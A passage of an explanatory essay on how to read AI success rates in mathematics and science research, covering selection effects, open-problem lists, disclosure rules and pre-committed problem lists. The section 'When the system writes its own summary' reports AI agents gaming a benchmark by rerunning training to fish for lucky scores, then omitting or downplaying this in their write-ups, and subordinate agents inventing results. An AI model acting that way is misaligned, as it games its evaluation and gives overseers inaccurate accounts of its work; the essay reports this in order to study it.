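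The contributors supplied the hardest problems they could, and the team kept the ones that AI could solve, which some benchmark makers throw out. But every problem had to have a known answer, so the list contains no question on which physicists are stuck. The team also steered contributors away from important open problems. The 98 percent therefore measures how well an agent calculates once somebody has found a question that existing methods can answer. Chandra and colleagues note that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, and they think the difficulty of finding such questions is part of the reason.

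The team graded GPT-6 Astra's answers by comparing them with the experts' numerical answers, and at first it marked several more as errors. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and in each case the model had been right. A fixed list with a flawed answer key would have counted these correct answers as failures.

The cost figure is also unusually complete because it includes the problem GPT-6 Astra got wrong. Its run cost $116 in total, or $2.33 per problem. Each agent had only one try per problem, so the scores could easily shift by a few points in a second run.

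**Protein design.** In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its GPT-6 models had designed to bind particular target molecules. About 11 percent of the tested designs bound their targets. OpenAI set the task, but a physical measurement determined the outcome, which leaves less room for generous grading. Specialized biology models helped choose which designs to test, so the 11 percent excludes proposals that were filtered out beforehand.

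**Inventing a training method.** *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which an agent had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent method developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

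On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training. When Epoch accounted for the slowdown and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

Epoch chose the task, judged the results, and has so far reported on only one task. The human method was also a success picked from the literature. Nobody knows how many human teams would have matched it if given the same assignment.

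**Open-ended research questions.** Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money for computing.

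The papers' original authors wrote the questions and then graded the agents' work on the conference's six-point scale, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they settled early on weak ideas and spent less than half of their $3,000 budget.

These graders knew the questions better than any ordinary reviewer. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Their results come from five runs: two pilots that weren't good enough to send to the authors, the two graded runs, and a fifth run with GPT-5.6 Sol that failed in much the same way. Before choosing Claude Opus 4.8, they also tried other models, including GPT-5.3 Codex,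 which they dropped because it couldn't use the agent software effectively.

| Test | Who chose the tasks | Who or what judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | Researchers who delegated them | OpenAI's estimate | 46% |
| Chandra and colleagues, 50 physics problems | Physicists who had solved them | Comparison with corrected answers | 49 of 50 for the best agent |
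| OpenAI's protein designs | OpenAI | Laboratory measurement | About 11% |
| Owen and Bye, one training method | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Neither of two models matched it |
| Kirgis and colleagues, two research questions | The team and the papers' authors | The papers' authors | 0 of 2 accepted |

The agents did best when an expert had already turned the question into a calculation with one right answer, and worst when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The table can't show how much of this gap is due to the type of task, because the physics test also used newer models than the two studies of AI research. In a newer result that points the same way, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

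### When the system writes its own summary

An AI agent that does research usually also writes the account of it, which adds another point at which failed attempts can be left out. Both models in Epoch's test inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, which is like publishing the best of 20 runs. The transcripts show that both models recognized that this would falsely raise their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

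The write-ups included little of this. Claude Fable 5's mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some of the scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the models were cheating deliberately or just confused, but either way a person had to check everything.

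The agents in the other study behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw records of the model's work and all the code it saved, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand, seven expected cherry-picking.

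One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents had a score to beat, and more runs could raise their own score by luck, while the other agents had to satisfy a reviewer. This is only a guess because both studies had so few runs.

Honest agents can still overstate a failure. In the study on detecting changed data, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent had presented some failed attempts as a null result. In its own final review, it raised nearly the same objection, but it only added caveats instead of trying something new.

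In both studies the researchers could correct the agents' accounts because they had the transcripts. A log is most trustworthy when the software around the agent automatically records every run, with its settings, cost and score, so that the agent can't leave out an attempt or describe it selectively. Such a log would have immediately shown the repeated runs in Epoch's test, though someone would still have to decide which were separate attempts and which were routine checks.

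### Why experiments need the file drawer more than proofs do

If an agent tests 1,000 useless changes to a training method at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about 50 will look like improvements. Ioannidis's calculation applies the same reasoning to whole fields of research.

A reader who knows about the 1,000 tests can correct for them, most simply by dividing the 5 percent threshold by 1,000 and accepting only results that chance would produce less than once in 20,000 tests. This requires an effect about four times its standard error, compared with about two for a single test. A reader who sees one promising change and no log will apply the ordinary standard and probably mistake chance for a real improvement. A formal proof needs no such correction, because earlier failed attempts don't affect whether it is valid.

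A laboratory test that sometimes reports binding when there is none has the same weakness as a fallible grader of proofs: if very few of the tested designs really bind, most of the hits may be false. An announcement of a single binding protein therefore means little without the number of designs tested. Once a second, independent test has confirmed that the protein binds, the number of failed designs hardly matters, because other laboratories can check the protein itself, much as they could check a proof.

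A claim that one training method beats another is harder to settle this way. The result can depend on the size of the model, the data and the effort put into the older method, as with the fluid equations. Repeating a large training run can also be expensive. Readers therefore depend more on the original team's account of what it tried.

The discarded experiments are also more useful than discarded proofs. If the tests were sensitive enough, most of the 1,000 useless changes are null results that could save another team from spending money on the same ideas. The failed reactions in the Haverford notebooks were useful for the same reason. An agent's log already contains the settings and scores, so publishing them would take far less work than copying reactions out by hand.

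## Whether the objection applies equally to people and machines

When OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, a commenter on the technology forum Slashdot wondered how many problems the company had tried before it solved one. Another replied, "much like regular human mathematicians?" and added that a person who solved even the easiest open problem would expect credit for it. The exchange, which appears below Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026), is a short version of an argument for treating people and machines equally:

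- People's failed attempts go unreported too.
- Nobody thinks less of a person's theorem because that person failed to prove others.
- So nobody should think less of a machine's theorem for that reason.

### The argument for equal treatment

Human mathematicians' failures mostly go unreported. *The Invisible Mathematicians*, an essay on academic career advice, lists what readers of a published paper never see, including dozens of failed approaches, abandoned versions, and months of work lost to a tiny error. A Slashdot commenter who claimed to be a mathematician guessed that they solved 5 percent or fewer of the problems they tried. That is one anonymous guess, but nobody seems to have measured the human success rate properly.

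Other sciences treat people's failures differently. Drug companies must register their trials because a hidden failure can change what a published success means. Regulators and journal editors required this of people long before AI could do research, so critics didn't invent the objection for machines.

The claim that nobody discounts a person's theorem because other people's attempts failed is true only once somebody has checked the proof. Tao writes that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So many have been wrong that anyone who receives a new one from a stranger has good reason to doubt it before reading it. That doubt disappears once a program has verified every step.

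Mathematicians have judged some AI proofs by the standard they use for people. According to Quanta Magazine, Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper that disproved the unit distance conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. Kontorovich compared OpenAI's zeta-function result to work that wins a Fields Medal.

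The argument therefore holds for existence claims that rest on a reliable check. When the check is fallible, treating people and machines equally means correcting for the number of tries in both cases. If a grader accepts 1 percent of wrong proofs, a person who submits three wrong proofs has about a 3 percent chance of getting one accepted, while a system that submits 980 wrong proofs will get about ten accepted. The same correction lowers confidence in the system's accepted proofs much more than in the person's.

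### Why people ask for a product's success rate

The argument doesn't apply to claims about success rates. Few people want to know how often Andrew Wiles succeeds, because nobody can hire him to work on another problem. But people do ask about success rates when choosing someone to do a job. A patient may ask how many of a surgeon's operations went well, for example, and wouldn't be satisfied with a description of the best one.

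AI companies sell their systems, so potential customers are in the patient's position. Another Slashdot commenter worked out that spending $2,000 on a problem with a $1 million prize makes sense only if the chance of success is above 0.2 percent. A list of solved problems doesn't show whether the chance is that high.

Customers can easily get worse results than the announcements suggest. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is not amenable. Xiaolei Wu had tried many times to settle the same question with ChatGPT, and later guessed that those attempts needed the newest model or more computing. Wu's account is in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the release. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) had reported in June that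 the tools performed unevenly when mathematicians tried them on their own.

In the same collection, Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. He said any serious scientific discussion "of their tools" required this information. OpenAI had given a rough total of the problems it had attempted. Wilton's complaint is about the tools, not the theorems, which fits the distinction between the two kinds of claim.

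### Differences between human and machine attempts

Human and machine attempts differ in several ways, which people can cite to argue that the objection doesn't apply equally to both. None of these differences affects whether a checked proof is valid, but some affect what a success shows about the solver.

**Machines can attempt far more problems than a person can.** Binder estimates that an average mathematics paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time research. If a serious attempt at an open problem took that long, a person could make about 108 attempts in a 40-year career. OpenAI tried 4,000 problems for one release. Suppose the person and the company each have a one in 1,000 chance of solving any given problem. The chance of solving at least one is then about 10 percent for the person and 98 percent for the company. One famous solution is therefore weaker evidence of skill when it comes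 from the company.

The reply is that mathematicians as a group also make a huge number of attempts, and newspapers cover the person who succeeds. Ten thousand careers of about a hundred attempts each would include about a million attempts. A company's 4,000 problems should therefore be compared with a whole profession's attempts, and nobody infers from Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a typical mathematician could have found it. Machines also don't always need many attempts. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which Gowers had already spent considerable time.

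**One system makes all the attempts.** Successes in mathematics come from many people with different abilities, whereas a company can sell copies of the system that produced its results. If that system solves 9 percent of a certain kind of problem, a customer who uses it on similar problems can expect to solve about 9 percent. This is a good reason to ask for a system's success rate, even though nobody asks for Andrew Wiles's.

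But the developer's rate predicts the customer's only if the customer gets the same model, spends about as much and uses it in a similar way. The model behind the October release was not on sale. Skill in prompting also matters. Quanta Magazine reports that Liam Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they misled it into treating the problem as easier. Bloom was surprised that, before the unit distance result, most of the new AI solutions on his website came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though several companies were also working on the problems. Customers may therefore do better or worse than the developer.

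When a company runs 4,000 problems through its own software, the software automatically records what happened to each one. The company therefore can't use the mathematician's excuse that writing up failures takes too much time.

A company might still have reason to keep the records private, since a nearly finished proof could help a competitor. In a September statement quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warned that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. He was concerned about mathematicians' research projects, but a company with a promising partial proof faces the same risk. That risk is a reason to withhold the ideas in a failed attempt, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts.

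Companies and researchers both gain from publicizing their successes, although a company may have far more money at stake. An impressive theorem can attract customers and investors, and a list of failures probably won't. Researchers need successes to get jobs and grants, and the social scientists who left their null results unwritten did so even though they had no product to sell.

**People learn from failure and pass on what they learn.** A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) describes the usual route to research mathematics as a slog through graduate school, "learning from endless failure". Tao says that authors can help others absorb a result by describing their false starts, whereas current AI tools reveal little about how they reached a solution, especially when the model is a corporate secret.

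There is some evidence that AI accounts contain less of this information. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 earlier papers by people on the same problems. Ding scored them using text classifiers trained on other papers, including one trained to distinguish papers about methods from announcements of results. The differences below are in standard deviations of the human papers' scores on the same problem.

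| Emphasis in the text | Higher in | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining methods | Human papers | 1.18 |
| Raising questions for later research | Human papers | 1.09 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | Human papers | 0.72 |
| Having solved the problem | AI accounts | 1.01 |
| Connecting different fields | AI accounts | 0.86 |

Part of this gap may be unrelated to AI. The people wrote while the problems were still open, so they said less about having solved them and more about what to try next. The classifiers also measure how people and companies present their work, not what anyone learned from it.

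Mathematicians often don't share their failures either, and machines may eventually learn from theirs. A reader of the Computational Complexity post recalled Tao saying that training AI to do research would require a database of failed attempts. A company with thousands of logs already has the material to build one. But if it uses the logs only to train its own next model, mathematicians won't benefit from the failures.

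### Why people score zero on a list of open problems

The editor of a list of open problems removes any problem that a person solves, so people necessarily score zero on the list. This can make an AI system that solves some of the problems seem to have beaten everyone who tried them.

Suppose mathematicians posed 1,000 problems in 1980. They worked hard on 400 of them and solved 300, but barely looked at the other 600. An AI system now tries every problem that is still open.

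| Problems | Posed in 1980 | Solved by people | Still open | Solved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 400 | 300 | 100 | 2 |
| Neglected | 600 | 0 | 600 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 62 |

People solved 75 percent of the problems they seriously tried. The AI system has solved 9 percent of the problems that people had not solved, and nearly all of its successes were on problems that people had ignored. Testing the system on the 300 problems that people solved would not make the comparison fair, because the solutions were probably in its training data.

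Real lists of open problems include many neglected ones. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that in October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across a problem on Bloom's website, number 339, that looked too straightforward to still be open. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* includes Tao's warning that people haven't necessarily spent 50 years working on a problem that has been open for 50 years.

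A list can give people a score above zero if it includes the problems that were open at some earlier date. Binder identified the most studied problems in each year from 1975, so his data include those that people later solved. Up to 2025, people solved about 1 percent of the top 300 each year. AI began solving many of them in May 2026, and almost a third of the top 300 were solved in about six months. At the earlier rate, that would have taken more than 25 years.

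This is much better evidence than a score of zero, because the human rate comes from problems of similar prominence. But that rate is still per year for the whole profession, not per attempt. AI companies may also have concentrated on famous problems in those six months, while mathematicians in earlier decades divided their time among many kinds of work.

The First Proof project has the opposite selection effect from a list of open problems. Its organizers accept only problems that a mathematician has already solved, so people as a group automatically score 100 percent, and an AI system can at best equal them. Concluding from First Proof that people are better than AI would be as misleading as concluding from a list of open problems that they are worse.

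### Why the remaining problems understate AI's ability

AI systems change these lists too. Suppose a model can solve 30 problems on a list of 100, and the editor removes them once the solutions appear. If its successor can solve those 30 plus seven more, it will score 7 out of the remaining 70. The published score will have fallen from 30 to 10 percent, although the newer model would have scored 37 percent on the original list.

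Something like this happened with FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose the list in August 2026 from problems that were still open, so it excluded three famous ones that AI had already solved: the unit distance conjecture and numbers 146 and 183. Adamczewski and Bloom say that each had been the subject of many earlier papers. If the list had included all three and GPT-6 Astra had solved them within the budget, its score would have been 5 out of 71, or 7 percent, instead of 3 percent.

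When Bloom started his website, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. AI has sped up this clearing. In the statement quoted by Willison, Tao describes good open problems as a resource that is "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Mathematicians can pose new problems, but these lack the decades of failed attempts that would show how hard they are.

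People's results on the remaining problems will also become harder to interpret. Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve Erdős problems because he saw no point once AI had started solving them. If others do the same, people will solve fewer of these problems even if their ability hasn't changed.

A list that includes neglected problems can make AI look better than people. Removing solved problems from the list can also make a newer model look worse than it is. Both effects can occur in the same list, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

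### Whether a low success rate means guessing

Emerald Book's *The 91% Failure Rate* (2026) cites OpenAI's 372 results on about 4,000 problems as evidence that AI is "a brute-force guessing machine". It claims that no human researcher would tolerate such a failure rate, and that a system that could really reason wouldn't need thousands of guesses.

The comparison with people has little support. The anonymous mathematician on Slashdot guessed at a failure rate of 95 percent or more. Failure rates also depend on the problems, since anyone can fail less often by choosing easier ones. Some open problems may be impossible to solve in the form a test requires. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10 to 40 percent of the problems in another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, are impossible in this way.

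Random guessing would also do far worse than 9 percent. Suppose a short proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step and only one correct sequence. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3 × 10^33 years to try all 10^50. A guesser can do well on a multiple-choice exam but would almost certainly score zero on 4,000 problems that require proofs.

A system can have a low success rate even if it gets most of the individual steps right. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* examines 11 attempts by a language model at the same problem under identical conditions. The answer was an exact large integer, and finding it took seven steps. Only one attempt produced the right number, but together the attempts covered most of the solution. If each step independently had a 71 percent chance of success,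 all seven would be right about 9 percent of the time (0.71^7), which matches one success in 11.

The kinds of results are also evidence against guessing. Trying one candidate after another can sometimes produce a counterexample, but not a general proof. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. They also point out that the results took an average of three hours of computing each, which rules out the swarm of 10,000 agents used on Navier–Stokes, although the Emerald Book article claims that OpenAI used the same method for both. In Binder's top 300, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the problems that people resolved over the previous decade.

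Like people, AI systems search for solutions, and some discard a great many bad ideas before they find a good one. A success rate can't show how much of a solution came from search and how much from insight. To find out, someone would have to read the records of the attempts.

### Whether famous solutions mean general mastery

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a few famous theorems that AI can now solve almost any mathematical problem. Binder's ranking shows how misleading the most famous problems can be.

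| Rank of problem | Resolved since May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 32% |

AI solved half of the top ten problems but 32 percent of all 300, so a reader who knew only about the top ten would overestimate the share of major problems AI could solve. Binder suggests that luck or extra effort may explain the higher figure for the top ten. Both figures combine the work of several companies and their users, so the share for any one system is probably lower.

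A system can solve a famous problem and then fail on one that a specialist has already solved. In the second round of First Proof, all four systems failed on the same three of the ten problems. Johannes Schmitt, who worked on one of the systems, told Nature that in some cases the systems seemed to lack "one more critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used. Newer systems have since done better on such problems. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't have shown that they could solve them, just as a person's proof of a famous theorem doesn't show that they could solve a colleague's problem in another field.

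### What a fair human comparison would need

The closest thing to an equal contest so far is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where high-school students have nine hours to solve a fixed set of problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores on the same problems the students were given. The organizers reported all the students' scores, good or bad. However, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organizers couldn't verify how much computing the models had used or whether people had helped them.

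A fair comparison between people and models in research mathematics would need the same problems, similar limits on effort and the same way of counting attempts. The problems would have to be new to both sides. Problems that people have already failed to solve would put people at a disadvantage, and problems with published solutions would favor a model that had read the solutions. Unpublished problems like those in First Proof would work if the mathematicians taking part were not the ones who had solved them. They would also need some expertise in the right field, because a number theorist's failure on a topology problem is weak evidence of what people can do.

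"The same effort" could mean the same time or the same money, and the two give very different comparisons. In FrontierMath Erdős, each attempt could last up to 72 hours. Giving one mathematician 72 working hours on each of the 68 conjectures would take nearly 4,900 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The $300 that paid for one AI attempt, however, would buy only a few hours of a mathematician's time. At $100,000 a year, 0.37 years of research costs $37,000, enough for more than 120 AI attempts.

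The organizers would also have to decide what counts as one human attempt. If ten mathematicians each try a problem and one solves it, people have a problem rate of 100 percent and an attempt rate of 10 percent, just as a model would with one success in ten runs. If the ten talk to each other, they are closer to a team of agents making a single attempt. If they may use AI, the test no longer measures what people can do without it. Such mixed work is common. *From Solvers to Research* includes an extract from Tao's register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which lists about twice as many collaborations between people and AI as results that AI produced on its own.

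Mathematicians could collect useful data with less effort from problems they already plan to work on. Each of Gowers's two stories about GPT 5.6 Pro compares people and the model on the same problem, but readers don't know how many of his other problems the model failed to solve. If a group of mathematicians wrote down each problem when they started it, gave a model one attempt with a fixed budget and recorded both outcomes after a year, they would have success rates for people and for the model. The problems would reflect the mathematicians' own tastes and strengths, which would probably favor the people. But both rates would come from the same list, including the problems that nobody solved.

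## Disclosure rules that would reveal the success rate

AI companies have the logs needed to calculate their own success rates, but outsiders can calculate them only if the companies publish enough of that information. In 2026 several groups of mathematicians drew up rules for how companies should announce results, though few of the rules concern failures.

### The advisory group's recommendations

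The most detailed rules come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI says on its website that OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and that they formed an independent group instead. The members accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

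OpenAI's September 21, 2026 announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise the company on releasing the solutions. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed eight days later and draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians.

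If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians normally do. Most of the recommendations concern proofs that nobody understands yet. For these, the company should:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently
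- have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper
- deposit the results in a repository that no AI company controls and that keeps a record of later changes
- publish, for each result, the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- provide formal proofs as far as possible, and state clearly which results lack them
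- explain how it came to use AI on each problem

A company that releases many results at once should also publish a document covering all of them that explains how it chose the problems and states how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve.

This last request would let outsiders calculate a success rate, but a company could follow it and still mislead them, because it would decide which failures were comparable after it knew the outcomes. Suppose it tried 1,000 problems, solved 50, and left out 700 of the 950 failures because it judged those problems harder. It would report 50 successes out of 300, or 17 percent, instead of 5 percent. The request also applies only to bulk releases, so a company that announced one theorem at a time would never have to give a count. The group did not ask for the number of attempts at each problem either, so a company could report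 the time and cost of only the successful run.

The document opens with a much bigger request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. If companies tested only models that everyone could use, outsiders could measure the success rates themselves and would rely less on the companies' counts. OpenAI rejected this request. In its *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central premise and urged mathematicians to stop working with it. The advisory group told the press that advising OpenAI did not amount to endorsing the results, The Express Tribune reported.

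### Three other statements

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published in June and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, encourages mathematicians to include a section in their papers disclosing the tools and computing resources they used. It also criticizes companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information that other scientists need to evaluate them. That information would include the number of failed attempts, but the declaration doesn't mention failures.

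It calls on people who work with AI companies to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues. Mathematicians don't expect colleagues to list the problems they failed to solve, so a company could meet those standards without disclosing any failures.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), posted in September, contains a statement by 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao. The statement does not mention failed attempts. The signatories object to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark at all, because they regard solving problems as a means to understanding. They were not asking for a better benchmark, which is what a more accurate success rate would provide.

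Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought 32 mathematicians together in October. The ten top recommendations in its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) don't mention failed attempts. The report does recommend giving people credit for meaningful partial progress, including when AI-generated work overlaps with it. That would give mathematicians a reason to write up some attempts that fell short, but it wouldn't reveal the success rate.

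### The smallest useful record

None of these documents sets out everything an outsider would need to calculate and interpret a success rate. The table lists nine items that together would be enough, and an error that each one prevents.

| Item | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A dated list of problems, fixed before the first attempt | Dropping failures from the list afterward |
| The rule for choosing the problems | Applying the rate to a different kind of problem |
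| The number of attempts at each problem | Mistaking one success in 50 tries for a reliable ability |
| The spending limit for each attempt | Comparing a $300 attempt with one that cost millions |
| The stopping rule | Ending the test at a lucky moment |
| The human input | Crediting the model with a mathematician's idea |
| The method of checking | Counting wrong answers, or answers to a different question |
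| The novelty check | Counting solutions already in print as new |
| The outcome of every attempt | Leaving out crashes, timeouts and unclear cases |

The stopping rule may look like a formality, but it can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves 5 percent of problems of a certain kind. Its developer tries them one after another, stops at the first success and reports the share solved so far. If the success comes on the fourth problem, the developer reports 25 percent. The average reported rate is

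(0.05 / 0.95) × ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percent, about three times the true rate, even though the developer has disclosed every attempt. A rule such as "all 100 problems, then stop" prevents this.

Human input is the hardest item to quantify. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) suggests rating results on two separate scales, one for mathematical significance and one for how much the AI contributed. Readers could then tell whether a mathematician proved an important theorem with a little help from a model or the model proved a minor theorem alone. Researchers should publish the prompts with the ratings, because people will disagree about how much a hint helped.

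The record should include who checked the literature for earlier solutions and how long they searched, since solutions that seem new can turn out to be old. It also needs to include the exact version of the model. OpenAI began training the model behind its autumn results on August 28, four days before it started working on Navier–Stokes. If training continued while the model worked on other problems, a single success rate would combine the results of several versions.

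Adamczewski and Bloom provide nearly the whole record for FrontierMath Erdős. However, Bloom calls his selection of problems "a very personal and subjective judgement", so nobody else could apply his rule and get the same list. He chose the problems beforehand, but there seems to be no public copy of the list from before the first runs. Readers have to trust the researchers that the list didn't change, which is easy here because neither was selling a model.

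### Committing to a list without revealing it

A company may have good reasons not to tell rivals which problems it is working on. It can still publish a cryptographic hash of its list before it starts, then release the list later to prove that it fixed the list in advance.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the code is 64 characters long, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. There is no known practical way to work back from the code to the file or to find two files with the same code. The company could use it as follows:

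1. It writes a file containing the problems, the selection rule, the limits and the stopping rule, and adds a long random string.
2. Before the first attempt, it publishes the hash of this file in a place where it can't change the date later. It also announces when it will reveal the file.
3. It runs the attempts.
4. On the announced date, it publishes the file with the outcomes. Anyone can compute the hash of the file and compare it with the one published earlier.

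The random string prevents rivals from guessing the list. Suppose a rival suspects that the company chose its list from 20 famous problems and knows how the company words them. There are only 2^20 possible selections, about a million, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds to find the match. A random string of 128 bits multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3 × 10^38.

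Robert Hooke used this idea in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. He revealed the solution two years later, so he could prove that he had already known the law in 1676 without telling anyone then what it was.

With a single hash, the company has to reveal either the whole list or nothing. It could instead publish a separate hash for each problem, each with its own random string. If it published 4,000 hashes and later revealed 300 of the problems along with their solutions, readers would know that it had solved 7.5 percent of the list. The other 3,700 problems would stay secret, so readers couldn't judge how hard they were.

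A hash proves only that a file existed on a certain date. A company could solve ten problems in private and then commit to a list of those ten, for an apparent success rate of 100 percent. It could also commit to many lists and reveal only the best one. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of problems, and its developer publishes hashes of 50 lists of ten problems each. The model has a 47 percent chance of solving at least four problems on at least one list, which the developer could then reveal to report a success rate of 40 percent or more.

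The second trick fails if companies have to publish all the hashes in one public place and readers treat every unopened list as a complete failure. The first trick is harder to prevent because someone would have to know what the company did before it published the hash.

### OpenAI's October release against this record

The table compares the release of 722 manuscripts with the nine items, based on OpenAI's announcement and the analysis by Leech and colleagues.

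| Item | What OpenAI disclosed | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dated list of problems | A total of about 4,000, but no list | Missing |
| Selection rule | None | Missing |
| Attempts per problem | Most results came from one prompt to one agent, but no count of repeated tries | Partial |
| Spending limit | An average amount of computing per result, but no limit | Partial |
| Stopping rule | None | Missing |
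| Human input | Prompts for ten proofs at most | Partial |
| Checking method | Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results | Partial |
| Novelty check | None described | Missing |
| Every outcome | The successes in full, the failures only as part of the total | Partial |

None of the nine items is complete. The most serious omission is the list of problems, because without it nobody can check the total of 4,000. The list would also be one of the easiest items to supply, since the company must have had the text of every problem to give it to the model.

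The release also only partly followed the advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI said how many problems it had attempted, but not how it had chosen them or whether the failures were of comparable difficulty. The group had asked for the time and cost of each result, but OpenAI gave an average for computing. It summarized the model's reasoning for only ten proofs. It put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository, although the group wanted one that no AI company controls. OpenAI said it was still looking into alternatives hosted by the mathematical community, and it promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases.

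OpenAI had come closer to a complete record in February, when it attempted all ten problems in the first round of First Proof, a list that outsiders had chosen. After the August announcement, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI had acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems. The article called for the company to commit to a set of open problems in advance and count every failure. Willison (2026) wanted to see the prompts. The October release partly met both requests, but a total published after the attempts is much weaker evidence than committing to a list of problems beforehand would have been.

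### Lists padded with easy problems

A company that has to publish a success rate can raise it by choosing easier problems. If a model solves 3 percent of hard problems and 60 percent of easy ones, adding 100 easy problems to a list of 100 hard ones would raise its success rate from 3 to 31.5 percent.

If the list is public, mathematicians can separate the two kinds of problem. If it isn't, the company could have someone sort the problems by difficulty or importance before the first attempt, and then report a success rate for each group. Epoch AI already sorts problems this way for another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board of three mathematicians assigns each problem to one of four tiers. To qualify for even the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must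 have worked on it.

A list can also contain several versions of the same problem, so that one idea counts as several successes. Bloom tried to avoid this by choosing problems where a solution to one would not immediately solve another. The exception is the plane-coloring problem, which accounts for three of the 68 conjectures. A proof of any one of them would disprove the other two, so a single argument could add three successes, or 4.4 percentage points, to a model's score. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different). Bloom thinks it possible, though unlikely, that one new insight could solve all seven.

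### Failures that would help rivals

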